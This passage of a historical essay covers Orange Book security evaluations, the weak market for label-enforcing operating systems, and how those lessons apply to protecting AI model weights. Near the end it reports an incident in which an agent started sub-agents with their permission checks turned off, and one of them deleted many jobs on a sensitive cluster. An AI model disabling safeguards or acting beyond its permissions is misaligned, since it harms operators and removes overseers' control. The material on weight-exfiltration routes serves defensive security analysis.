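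The evaluators settled questions through official interpretations, which worked like legal precedents. According to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, a group of experienced evaluators proposed an interpretation, Dockmaster's users commented on it, and the group revised it, sometimes several times. Schaefer says this took from weeks to years.

Vendors often could not wait that long. Until the interpretation was final, evaluators could not reliably tell a company which of two designs would pass, and a wrong choice was very expensive to correct. Some companies canceled products because the hardware had become obsolete in the meantime.

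### Design documents and part-time teams

For C2 and B1, the Orange Book requires a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test documents and a limited design description. Lipner writes that by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even at C2, because they could not understand the products without them. Vendors' existing documents often left out components or described an older version. Vendors therefore added staff or hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

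By 1998, the center had standard formats for these documents at C2 and B1. A vendor had to summarize the architecture, list every security-relevant interface, explain how the product met each requirement, and index its tests. With the formats, vendors knew what to expect and could reuse existing material, but the formats also made the extra documents a permanent part of the process.

There were few evaluators, and Sibert says that evaluating a single system was never anyone's full-time job. The AT&T team had six members: three from the center, two from MITRE and one from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The search for flaws in Multics took one or two person-years, spread over about six months and done mostly in week-long meetings.

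Multics was delayed in part because the evaluators at first dealt only with Honeywell's federal division, which did not develop it. Sibert recalls that explaining where the development took place "turned a corner" for the evaluation.

Many evaluators were also new to the field. Schaefer received complaints that recent graduates were judging the work of much more experienced developers. The center had hoped its teams would help vendors solve design problems, but they rarely did, partly because government employees had to avoid appearing to direct a contractor.

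### Criteria creep

People in the program called the cumulative effect of interpretations "criteria creep". Schaefer says the interpretations always seemed to add requirements instead of just clarifying existing ones. A vendor could start an evaluation under one reading of the Orange Book and have to meet a stricter one before the end.

Boebert describes the effect on competitors. One vendor completes an evaluation based on how the criteria were interpreted at the time. Two years later, a second vendor seeks the same class, but the evaluators have become stricter because attackers have become more capable, so the second vendor spends more to get the same rating.

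The center could not easily keep its ratings consistent as its interpretations changed. If it froze its interpretations, it would give new ratings to systems that no longer met current security standards. If it re-evaluated earlier products, their vendors would have to pay again for ratings they already had. If it did neither, two products with the same rating could have passed different tests, and a buyer could not tell this from the rating alone.

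Criteria creep made the cost of a rating hard to predict, which mattered most for products at the higher classes, where development took longest. Boebert's conclusion that creep "killed the whole idea" of evaluation goes too far, since the center rated more products in 1994 and 1995 than in all of the 1980s.

### What the evaluators found missing

The center's senior staff partly blamed the evaluators for the delays. Schaefer thought the team evaluating Multics was going out of its way to find fault, and pressed the center's management to end the stalemate. Sibert replies that the senior staff had an idealized picture of Multics, based on what Schell remembered from a decade earlier. Multics lacked explicitly required features, such as a log of successful accesses. "They gave us the book," Sibert says, arguing that it should have been written differently if it was meant to require something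 else.

David Bell's experience supports the evaluators. Bell, co-author of the Bell-LaPadula model, was working at the NSA during the evaluation and read the Multics documents over a weekend. The documents cited the model but did not connect it to the design. Bell drafted a table that matched each Multics function to one or more of the model's rules, and the Multics team corrected some entries and added functions it had previously left out. B2 required a formal policy model, so the missing connection was a real gap in the evidence, and Bell, a government employee, had to do much of the work to fill it.

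The center's first public draft of the criteria named RACF, IBM's security add-on for its mainframes, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the product received only C1. Lipner recalls that RACF did not keep data from deleted files out of new ones. Schaefer instead blames IBM's decision to let customers turn off auditing. In both accounts, IBM left out a required protection because it would slow the machine down.

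Strict readings of the criteria could also produce odd results. KVM/370, the secure version of VM/370, was another of the center's original examples, for class A1. Its kernel could not identify individual users inside a virtual machine, so it failed requirements for C1 and C2. The evaluators wanted to allow only one person per virtual machine. Without that restriction, by Schaefer's account, a system designed for the highest class would have received a D.

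### Carrying a rating to a new version

The center's answer to version lag was the Rating Maintenance Phase, or RAMP, which let a vendor extend a rating without a complete re-evaluation.

1. The vendor assigns employees to act as security analysts, and the center trains them.
2. An analyst examines each change to the product and its effect on security.
3. The vendor presents the security-relevant changes to the center's review board.
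4. If the NSA approves, it lists the new version under the old rating, and the vendor updates the evaluation report.

At first, RAMP covered only classes C1 to B1. The center hoped to extend it to B2 and above, but Schaefer says its staff could not agree on how. The products with the strongest assurance were therefore the hardest to keep current. A vendor that wanted a higher class for a product also needed a complete evaluation.

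RAMP relied on vendors to judge their own changes. This was quicker than sending in a new team, but an analyst who overlooked the effect of a change might never report that change to the board. By 1998, RAMP was mandatory for every product in the program, and vendors did all the analysis at C2 and B1.

Keeping a high rating took a lot of work, even with trained staff. Gary Dixon, who reviewed changes to Multics for about two years, describes Honeywell's process after the B2 rating. Each change to the trusted software went through the normal code review and then a separate security review. Developers ran security tests, and trained staff checked the output. The change then had to run on machines in Cambridge and Phoenix and at MIT before customers got it. Dixon remembers the security reviews finding only a few minor problems. The reviews may not have been worth the effort, or developers may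 have been more careful because they knew someone would check.

### Patches and frozen configurations

Security patches made the same conflict more acute. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged in its guide that testing could not guarantee the absence of flaws, and that a newly reported flaw might change a product's rating. If the vendor fixed the flaw, the customer had to choose between keeping the rated software with a known flaw and installing a fix that the rating did not cover.

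Other countries had the same problem. The UK ITSEC Scheme certified products under Europe's equivalent of the Orange Book. Its *Certified Product List* told customers to check for weaknesses discovered since certification and to ask whether anyone had evaluated the patches. It gave "no assurance whatsoever" for hot-fixes, the quick repairs that customers downloaded from vendors. Oracle later put customers in the same position by advising them to patch its certified Linux, even though patching took the system out of its evaluated configuration.

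The National Research Council proposed a different order, in which independent experts would review a product's design early, when mistakes are cheapest to correct. The vendor would then release the product after ordinary testing, and outsiders would evaluate its code using experience from customers' sites. Vendors would include repairs in normal releases. The council thought this would handle new versions more easily than RAMP did.

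The council admitted that the first customers would have had less protection under its plan, and it expected cautious buyers to wait. The plan would have suited ordinary commercial systems better than a machine that held Top Secret data and served users with only Secret clearances, because a flaw discovered in use might already have exposed the data. The council recommended building its new standards from C2 and B1, not from the higher classes.

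### The Common Criteria and the 2014 statement

The center evaluated products only from American companies, so other countries set up their own programs, and vendors had to pay for two evaluations of the same product. The Common Criteria was meant to end this duplication. The NSA also planned to move evaluations at B1 and below to accredited commercial laboratories, which vendors would pay. This made more evaluators available but left each laboratory dependent on fees from the companies whose products it judged.

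The early Common Criteria evaluations still required design documents and still involved frequent interpretations. Certification also came long after release, about 19 months later for Solaris 10 with Trusted Extensions. Lipner writes that by then independent researchers were finding security flaws in commercial products, and that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. As early as 2005, some national programs began to doubt that the process worked.

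On March 17, 2014, the National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the US program, issued a statement on general-purpose operating systems. According to Lipner's summary, broad evaluation of such systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, so the program would instead run narrowly defined tests of particular features. The National Research Council had proposed nearly the opposite, putting independent design review first.

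The poor record of evaluated products mainly reflects the lower evaluation classes. Of the 76 Orange Book evaluations in Lipner's table, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. The later commercial certificates mostly covered large systems that nobody could analyze completely. These results support the decision to stop reviewing such systems in depth, but they are weak evidence on whether closely examining a small kernel is worth the money.

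In 2026 the US program still tests features instead of whole systems, and it offers no equivalent of the B2 rating that Multics received. Certificates based on feature tests are also still tied to a single version. BAE's current Canadian certificate, for example, lists only STOP 8.8.2.

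## Why few customers outside defense bought label-enforcing systems

Vendors might have tolerated slow evaluations if a rating had brought in enough customers, and early forecasts suggested it would. In 1972 the Anderson panel estimated that the lack of multilevel systems cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Lipner points out that the panel said almost nothing about the commercial computer industry. The panel assumed the government would finish the research and ask for bids, and that capable suppliers would respond. By 1983 the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, soon add labels to reach B1, and meanwhile build the B2 to A1 systems that multilevel work needed. It also expected commercial customers to want labels.

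The panel's $100 million was an estimate of waste, not of what anyone would spend. In 1996 Sun estimated the worldwide market for compartmented mode workstations at about $100 million, or roughly $25 million in 1972 dollars.

### What vendors submitted

Lipner counted 76 completed Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998.

| Class | Evaluations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 1 | 1% |
| C2 | 32 | 42% |
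| B1 | 28 | 37% |
| B2 | 6 | 8% |
| B3 | 5 | 7% |
| A1 | 4 | 5% |

The count includes repeat evaluations of new versions, so it overstates the number of products. Two of the six B2 evaluations were of Trusted XENIX. The count also measures what vendors offered rather than sales.

Even so, it shows that the forecast failed above B1. Many vendors added labels but stopped at that rating. IBM told a National Research Council committee that it would bring its major operating systems up to B1 but was reluctant to go higher. Lipner writes that as the NCSC shifted its attention to C2, vendors no longer started new systems aimed at B2 or above. Most labeled products therefore had a B1 rating, which Smith notes the Defense Department's own guidance did not recommend for multilevel use.

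### C2 by '92

The government lowered its target in July 1987, when NTISSC, the committee that set security policy for national security systems, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987). The policy gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared computers up to C2 if their users were not all authorized to see all the classified or sensitive data on them. The NCSC promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92."

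C2 was a minimum, and a site might need more protection depending on its risk assessment. But the committee set no deadline for labels, even on machines whose users held different clearances. An agency could also exempt a system if an official explained in writing that the change would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay operations.

Lipner thinks the policy worked. Most vendors had their standard operating systems rated C2, so government customers could hardly avoid buying a rated one. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, an essay on the criteria, names the policy as one reason why Microsoft built stronger security into Windows NT than into its earlier systems. However, MacKenzie and Pottinger report that in 1996 the C2 rating covered Windows NT only on a stand-alone machine with the floppy drive disabled.

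According to Lipner, it was clear by 1990 that commercial customers would not use labels. He gives a different reason for the NCSC's change of emphasis, which he thinks was probably due in part to its leaders accepting the limitations of the Bell-LaPadula model. The model was unusable without exemptions that undermined its soundness.

### The decline of trusted UNIX

IBM's secure version of XENIX shows how a large vendor lost interest. Luckenbaugh (2025), the system's lead developer, recalls in *Government-Issue UNIX?* writing the mandatory access controls over a weekend. Getting them rated was much harder. The evaluators went through "dozens of rounds" of what Luckenbaugh calls "bring me a rock" requests, in which a vendor learns what the evaluators want only when they reject each attempt.

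IBM gave up and in 1989 handed the project to Trusted Information Systems, a company founded by Stephen Walker, who had started the effort to evaluate commercial products while he was a Pentagon official. Luckenbaugh says IBM sold the system, while Lipner says IBM gave it away.

The later uses that people remember resemble guards. In *What happened with XENIX?*, Natalie (2020) describes a contract to add a second network connection to the system, which Natalie believed the customer used to check data moving from one secure network to another. Luckenbaugh mentions an NSA installation, perhaps in the mid-1990s, that may also have been a guard.

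Much less information is available about the other products.

| Product line | Class | Price or demand | Last known position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted XENIX (IBM, then Trusted Information Systems) | B2 | IBM stopped marketing it | In use in the 1990s |
| UTS/MLS (Amdahl, for mainframes) | B1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trusted IRIX (SGI) | B1 | Unclear | SGI stopped making IRIX computers in 2006 |
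| Labeled HP-UX (Hewlett-Packard) | B1 | Workstation version up to about $2,995 in 1996, by Sun's account | Still in use in late 1999 |
| Labeled VMS and UNIX (Digital) | B1 | Workstation version up to about $2,995 in 1996, by Sun's account | Compaq bought Digital in 1998 |
| SecureWare's workstation software | B1 | Ran out of buyers for its network protocol | Unclear |

The workstation prices come from Sun, which was comparing them with the price of its own $995 product and had an interest in making rivals look expensive. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program confirms that every compartmented mode workstation evaluated by January 1998 was rated B1, whatever extra features it had.

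These vendors also tried to agree on common programming interfaces through a draft standard, POSIX.1e, so that an application written for one secure UNIX could run on another. They abandoned it at draft 17. Theodore Ts'o, a Linux developer whose message Luckenbaugh quotes, blames a lack of commercial demand. Solaris and IBM's AIX included parts of early drafts, but few customers would have switched between them for those features. Companies therefore saw little reason to keep sending engineers to the meetings and dropped out one by one.

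### Did companies need secrecy labels?

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that the Orange Book addressed the wrong problem for business. A bank worries more about fraud and error than about keeping its records private, so it needs integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the records improperly.

Suppose a clerk wants to pay a supplier that does not exist. The clerk's process and the payment file have the same label, so the Bell-LaPadula rules allow the clerk to add the payment. Clark and Wilson proposed two controls that companies had used on paper for centuries:

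- **Well-formed transactions.** The clerk cannot edit the payment file directly. Only an approved payment program can change it, and that program requires a matching order and delivery record.
- **Separation of duty.** Different employees must enter the order, the delivery and the payment, so the clerk cannot commit the fraud without accomplices.

To enforce these controls, the computer needs a list of which users may run which programs on which data. It cannot enforce them by comparing two labels alone.

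LOCK provides some evidence for this argument. Smith writes that its type enforcement captured key features of the Clark-Wilson approach. Type enforcement was also the part of LOCK that reached companies, through the Sidewinder firewall, while mostly military and government customers used the secrecy labels.

The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a 1991 chapter of *Computers at Risk*, describes the problems corporate security officers dealt with. In one typical case, two managers copied valuable company data and tried to sell it. In another, an employee lowered certain customers' bills for a fee. Their jobs already gave them the access they misused, so labels would probably not have stopped them. Security officers mainly wanted better logs and tools for finding suspicious patterns in them.

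Most companies also lacked the clearances and classifications that labels depend on. A manufacturer would first have had to sort its documents into levels and decide which employees could see each level. Multics customers outside defense had label enforcement in the standard product, but they kept everything at a single label.

Some evidence suggests that there was unmet demand. The National Academies describe a customer who rejected the Orange Book's features, then described a need for mandatory access control and complete auditing in other words. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program argued that companies could use mandatory controls to protect product plans, marketing and personnel decisions. But the Computer Security Act of 1987 barred the program from addressing commercial needs directly. Vendors had to show that defense or intelligence agencies would buy a product before the program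 would evaluate it.

Companies eventually adopted part of the label mechanism. Red Hat, for example, uses categories to keep containers apart. But this requires no clearances or ordered levels, which supports Clark and Wilson's view that businesses had little use for the military scheme.

### Separate products that cost more and arrived late

Smith observes that vendors usually sold label enforcement in a separate operating system that was slower and more expensive than their standard one. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which high assurance and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date by the time they went on sale. Buyers then chose newer, cheaper, less secure products, and low sales further raised the cost of each secure copy.

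Timing also hurt vendors that succeeded. The National Academies found that a company with a new security feature could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected it as standard. Products typically took three to six years to develop, and evaluation often came so late that newer technology had already replaced them.

Trusted XENIX fits this explanation because IBM tired of the evaluation, not of writing the software. Digital's VAX security kernel also fits, because its hardware was already slow and expensive when Digital cancelled the kernel. Multics does not fit, because Honeywell included labels in every copy and the NCSC considered their effect on speed insignificant. LOCK was also nearly as fast as ordinary UNIX on its benchmark, but its developers still had to turn it into a mail guard to find users.

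Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 is probably the best test of whether high prices and old versions held back sales. Its labels came with the ordinary product, and it received its certificate about 12 weeks after release, yet few machines seem to use the multilevel policy even now. Customers still have to repair the programs that the policy breaks. But the case suggests that high prices and old versions reduced sales to people who wanted labels, and that removing those drawbacks persuaded few others.

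### One cheap computer for each level

Falling hardware prices gave buyers another way to keep data at different classifications apart. By the early 1990s an office could add a PC for each network, whereas in 1972 it would have needed another mainframe. The VAX kernel and LOCK support this explanation, since their developers had designed them for time-sharing and their customers had moved to desktop machines.

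Other cases are harder to explain this way. Trusted XENIX ran on a PC, and the compartmented mode workstations were desktop machines designed to replace several others. SCOMP also sold badly, even though it got its rating in December 1984, before the move to separate PC networks that hurt LOCK. Later, NetTop and its successors attracted thousands of users who wanted fewer computers on their desks, so the cost of extra hardware still mattered. Those users chose isolated virtual machines over labeled files.

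Cheap computers help explain why defense agencies could manage without labels, but they explain little about companies that had no classification levels to separate.

### A small customer that waived its own rules

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. Honeywell's experience supports this. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a source who put sales of the original SCOMP at "under 30" and said it never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3. Honeywell therefore did no more formal proofs and aimed for B3.

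Export controls made the market look even smaller, although the National Academies reported that the government had granted every license application for highly rated systems in the previous three years.

Agencies also failed to insist on the security they asked for. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's sources remembered requests for bids with strong security requirements that officials later "waived, watered down." The National Research Council committee examined 30 requests from 1989, 10 from the Defense Department and 20 from civilian agencies:

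- Five had no security requirements at all.
- Thirteen cited standards from the NCSC or its civilian counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but three of the five defense requests in this group named no Orange Book class.
- Thirteen required access control.
- Six required auditing.

This is a small sample, and some of the computers may have held nothing sensitive. But the same committee found cases in which the purchasing process weakened security requirements. Vendors could object that a strict rule limited competition, and agencies short of money could make security an optional extra. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement from one purchase of personal computers because no suitable product met it.

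A government customer could also buy a label-enforcing product without waiting for a rating. Sybase spent five years developing a database to meet B1 and released it in February 1990, before the NCSC had finished its criteria for databases. The Air Force adopted it anyway for the Global Decision Support System. This suggests that there was demand for labels within defense, but it also shows why a vendor might doubt that a rating was worth the expense. The National Academies concluded that a lack of rated products had not noticeably hurt vendors' sales, because customers bought whatever was available and compatible with their existing equipment.

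### Did procurement fail a technology that worked?

Roger Schell argues that high-assurance technology worked and that government procurement failed to use it. He had a commercial interest in this argument, since he was still president of Aesec when Yost interviewed him. Lipner, who emphasizes the lack of a market, also has a stake in the dispute because he cancelled the VAX kernel.

An NSA telephone program lends Schell some support. For the STU-III, a telephone that encrypts calls, the NSA had five companies compete on designs, and three went on to make them. They had telephones on sale less than three years after the contracts, and the price of secure communication fell from more than $10,000 a unit to about $2,000. In 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand, mostly to lend to contractors so that both ends of a call would have one. Labeled operating systems never received comparable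 promotion. However, a telephone is easier to promote this way because its buyers do not need to replace their application programs.

SCOMP best supports Schell's argument. It had an A1 rating and was available to buy, but government customers bought very few. GEMSOS also reached A1 without finding a large market. The VAX kernel is weaker support, since it lacked Ethernet and never completed its evaluation. LOCK is more direct evidence against his argument, because Smith judged it too unreliable for serious use despite its formal assurance. These systems could enforce labels, but customers also needed networks, applications and reliability.

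If agencies had enforced their own requirements, more high-assurance products would probably have survived as specialized defense equipment, and their makers might have earned enough to fix some of these shortcomings. But stricter government purchasing would not have given banks and manufacturers a reason to adopt military classification levels.

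## What the record implies for AI laboratories

Secrecy labels are more useful to an AI laboratory than to a bank. A laboratory's most valuable files hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to develop it and could remove its safeguards. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft.

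### Using the weights without copying them

The secret is the model's weights, which fit in a few files of several terabytes. Customers, researchers and AI agents all need the model's answers, and the programs that compute those answers have to read the weights. Almost nobody needs to copy the weights out of the data center.

Two labels, Weights and Research, could describe this arrangement, with Weights dominating Research. Suppose an agent working at Research wants the model's help with a program.

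1. The agent sends a question to the inference server, the program that runs the model. The question moves up, so the Bell-LaPadula rules allow it.
2. The server runs at Weights and reads the weight files.
3. If the agent tries to open those files itself, the system refuses, because that would be reading up.
4. If a Trojan horse in the server tries to copy the weights into a Research file, the system refuses that too.
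5. The server sends back its answer. This is writing down, so the rules forbid it as well.

The server exists to perform step 5, so the laboratory would have to exempt it or send every answer through a trusted process. Officers in the Military Message Experiment needed such exemptions for some of their replies, but a laboratory would need one for every answer its model gives. Either way, a Trojan horse could hide pieces of the weights in the answers.

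Slow covert channels took up much of the A1 developers' time, but they are hardly a threat to model weights, because the weights are so large. The Multics evaluators' demonstration program leaked 110 bits a second. At that rate, two terabytes of weights (1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits) would take about 4,600 years to leak. Slow channels do threaten small secrets such as encryption keys. A 256-bit key would leak in under three seconds, and anyone who had already copied the encrypted weights could then read them.

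### What laboratories and their advisers have published

Most public work on the problem starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that defines five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a laboratory's own controls. In May 2025 it announced more than 100 controls under its ASL-3 standard. Its *Risk Report: February 2026* describes ten, several of which resemble parts of older military systems.

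| Anthropic's control | Closest counterpart in multilevel systems |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud policies that block writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter | The no-write-down rule |
| Separate network segments for environments of different sensitivity | One network per classification |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Two-person login for system programmers |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | The Multics limiter on covert channels |
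| Only approved software on employees' devices | GEMSOS's cryptographic seals on software |

ASL-3's threat model is narrower than the Pentagon's. It covers criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic counts anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights as a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill. The people best placed to copy the weights are therefore out of scope, as are states that use previously unknown flaws. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's summary of the next edition, Anthropic still excluded both groups in August and said that no leading developer could yet stop them.

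Other companies have promised less, or less precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to follow RAND's recommendations and make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors." The plan had no measurable security thresholds, so the review gave it no credit for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some developers have made no public security commitments.

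Anthropic's published controls do not include an operating system that enforces labels on files and processes, and no other laboratory seems to have said that it runs one. This is weak evidence about what laboratories run, because they keep some of their defenses secret, and one that used SELinux's type enforcement on its servers might not think it worth announcing.

The government's networks keep classification levels separate when Anthropic's models handle classified data. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies, runs in Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds, and all its users hold at least a Secret clearance. NetTop's inventors described this arrangement as "multiple single level".

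The most specific proposal for going further is a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its authors worked with security staff from several laboratories and want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft also relies on separation:

- The laboratory's internal network has no connection to any outside network.
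- Inside it are "weight enclaves," isolated groups of machines that are the only ones with direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays within one building.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if attackers control the software inside.
- Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can program there interactively.
- Staff belong to one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each step up.

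The draft's levels for staff look like clearances, but it mostly uses networks, walls and hardware to enforce them. According to the draft, private background checks may not be enough, and laboratories may need the government's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach that level.

### How far the Pentagon's Multics is a precedent

The Air Force Data Services Center's problem resembled an AI laboratory's in some respects. It needed only a few labels, and people's roles changed slowly. Its programmers wrote software that ran on data they were not allowed to see, much as a laboratory's researchers might write training code without permission to copy the resulting model. Both could also control who entered the building.

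The designers of the Multics controls counted on cleared, cooperative users, but a laboratory that wants to stop foreign intelligence services cannot count on having them. The Defense Department's 1985 guidance gives a rough idea of how much harder this makes the problem. If model weights count as Top Secret and staff count as uncleared, the risk index is 5, which the guidance put beyond the technology of the day. Treating the staff as equivalent to Secret-cleared users lowers the index to 2 and the requirement to B2. The comparison is loose, because nobody has officially classified the weights, but it shows how much vetting staff matters.

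A laboratory's software also changes much faster than a rated system, which had to stay fixed. Researchers and agents rewrite training code every day. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by keeping experimental code outside the enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges. This burdens researchers who study a model's internals, because their tools need direct access to the weights and would have to be tested and signed after each change.

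Jobs are larger too. One Multics machine could check every access to its own memory, but a training run spreads over thousands of machines, which would all have to handle labels consistently. The network cards in such clusters often copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's without involving the kernel for each packet. A labeled kernel could check the connection when a program set it up, but not the individual packets that CIPSO was meant to mark.

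AI agents strengthen the case for mandatory rules. In an incident that ai.rud.is describes, old instructions led an agent at Anthropic to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. On a labeled system, the new agents would have kept their parent's label whatever options the parent chose. The label would have stopped them from copying data to a lower label, but not from deleting jobs with the same label. Type enforcement could have prevented the deletion if the agents' domain had no right to delete other users' jobs.

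### The GPU driver inside the trusted computing base

Training and inference run on graphics processors, which need a driver. On Linux, part of the driver runs inside the kernel. An attacker who takes over that part can read memory and switch off SELinux, so the driver code in the kernel belongs to the trusted computing base of any labeled Linux system that uses these processors.

The driver also becomes responsible for keeping programs' data separate once a program has opened a file. The kernel compares labels when an inference server opens the weights. The server then asks the driver to give the GPU access to the data, and the driver sets up the tables that control which memory each program's GPU work can reach. The kernel's labels do not follow the weights into the GPU's memory, so a driver error there could let a program at Research read data that belongs to a program at Weights.

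Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, published the source code of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022. The code has at least several hundred thousand lines, compared with about 149,000 in ring 0 of the Multics version that earned a B2 rating. But on its newer chips Nvidia had moved much of the driver's work into firmware for a small processor on the GPU, and that firmware is still closed. The libraries that programs use to access the GPU are also closed, although they run outside the kernel. An outside evaluator can read the kernel modules but cannot check the firmware against a specification, as A1 would have required.

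The published code still has serious bugs. In October 2025 Nvidia fixed one, CVE-2025-23280, in which the Linux driver could keep using memory after releasing it. An attacker might use such a flaw to gain greater privileges. This is the kind of coding mistake that gave the Multics evaluators control of ring 0.

GPU confidential computing reduces the software a laboratory has to trust, but that software still includes the GPU driver. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's software cannot read it. The GPU proves its identity and firmware version, then exchanges encrypted data with that virtual machine. The laboratory no longer has to trust the host's operating system with its model weights, but the driver now runs inside the protected virtual machine with the weights.

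This matters because most laboratories rent at least some of their computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Confidential computing is a partial answer because it protects against a host's software but generally not against someone with physical access to the chips. Thiergart and colleagues also object that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor for isolation. They want the GPU to decrypt weights only inside itself and block host access, so that even attackers who controlled the driver couldn't read the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, takes a similar approach.

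On current chips, an attacker might also export the weights by combining several authorized operations, and Thiergart and colleagues know of no product that prevents this. They see promise in two remedies. One is Ascend-CC's method of using firmware to verify the sequence of tasks that the chip runs. The other is for a laboratory to allow only GPU programs that it has verified cannot export data, alone or in combination. For the most sensitive government uses, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware to hold the weights, on the grounds that confidential computing is not secure enough. Chip features take years to develop, so laboratories cannot add them at short notice.

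### What label checks would cost in speed

Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion. If security reduces its speed by a fraction *f*, restoring the lost output takes extra hardware worth

$10 billion × *f* / (1 − *f*).

| Loss of speed | Extra hardware |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | $101 million |
| 5% | $526 million |
| 10% | $1.11 billion |

Label checks alone should cost far less than any of these, because they happen when a program opens or maps a file, and a GPU spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. If each machine opens 10,000 files an hour and each check adds 10 microseconds, the machine loses a tenth of a second an hour, or about 0.003 percent, which is worth roughly $280,000 of hardware. If each check took the 16.2 milliseconds that SCOMP needed to map a segment, the loss would be 4.5 percent, so the estimate depends on modern kernels being fast.

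Mistakes in the labels would probably cost more than the checks. With its price spread over five years, a $10 billion cluster costs about $228,000 an hour. If a mislabeled file stops a job that uses the whole cluster, the laboratory loses more in an hour and a quarter than all the checks cost. Red Hat's warning that many denials are hard to fix therefore matters more to a laboratory's budget than the speed of the checks.

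Stronger measures could raise the loss to the range shown in the table. Digital's fuzzy time used 5 to 6 percent of the VAX's processor time, and the same share of this cluster would be worth $526 million to $638 million. A laboratory that cared only about protecting its weights could leave out fuzzy time, because the weights are too large to leak quickly through timing channels. Encrypting all traffic between GPUs, as Thiergart and colleagues want, is harder to avoid and could be more expensive, since the chips exchange data constantly during training.

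### What an evaluation would cost in delay

The B2 evaluation of Multics took 33 months from start to rating. Nvidia issued security updates for its GPU drivers about once a quarter in 2025, so an evaluation of that length would span about 11 of them. Even AT&T's B1 product, whose formal phase took 12 months, would have fallen four updates behind. These counts are low because they leave out ordinary driver releases and Linux updates. An Orange Book rating also applied only to specific hardware, and Nvidia now releases new data center chips about once a year.

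Attackers would improve in the meantime. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

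| Length of evaluation | Driver security updates | Growth in task length at 4.7 months per doubling | Growth at 8 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months, as for AT&T | 4 | 6 times | 3 times |
| 33 months, as for Multics | 11 | 130 times | 17 times |

Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long. But even under the slower one, attackers at the end of an evaluation would have much better tools than the evaluators had at the beginning.

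No laboratory is likely to wait as long as the Multics evaluation took. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The Multics evaluation lasted about 24 times as long. Laboratories also change their own rules quickly. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists three new versions that took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026.

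### Cheaper proofs and faster attacks

AI has reduced the labor that formal proof requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days. It contained 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher's direction. They used a third as many output tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces), and their proof was a seventh as long. By comparison, LOCK's formal assurance took almost 19 person-years and was never finished.

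Proving a kernel secure is different from proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and whose meaning everyone agrees on. A kernel's developers first have to write down what "secure" means for their system, and a proof from the wrong specification is worthless, as Peter Neumann argued in defense of A1. The first team of agents also gave the second 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved. No number of agents could prove anything about Nvidia's closed firmware without Nvidia's cooperation. Only 12 percent of the flaws found in LOCK's mail guard concerned labels, so the proofs would have missed most of them.

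Agents that write proofs would help most with matching code to a specification, which people did by hand for A1, and they could repeat the work for every release. If redoing a proof takes a day or two, a vendor can patch its kernel and keep the proof current. That would remove much of the conflict between patching a system and keeping its rating, which lasted throughout the Orange Book years. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a laboratory could use proofs from agents it did not fully trust, provided that people checked the specification and the tools.

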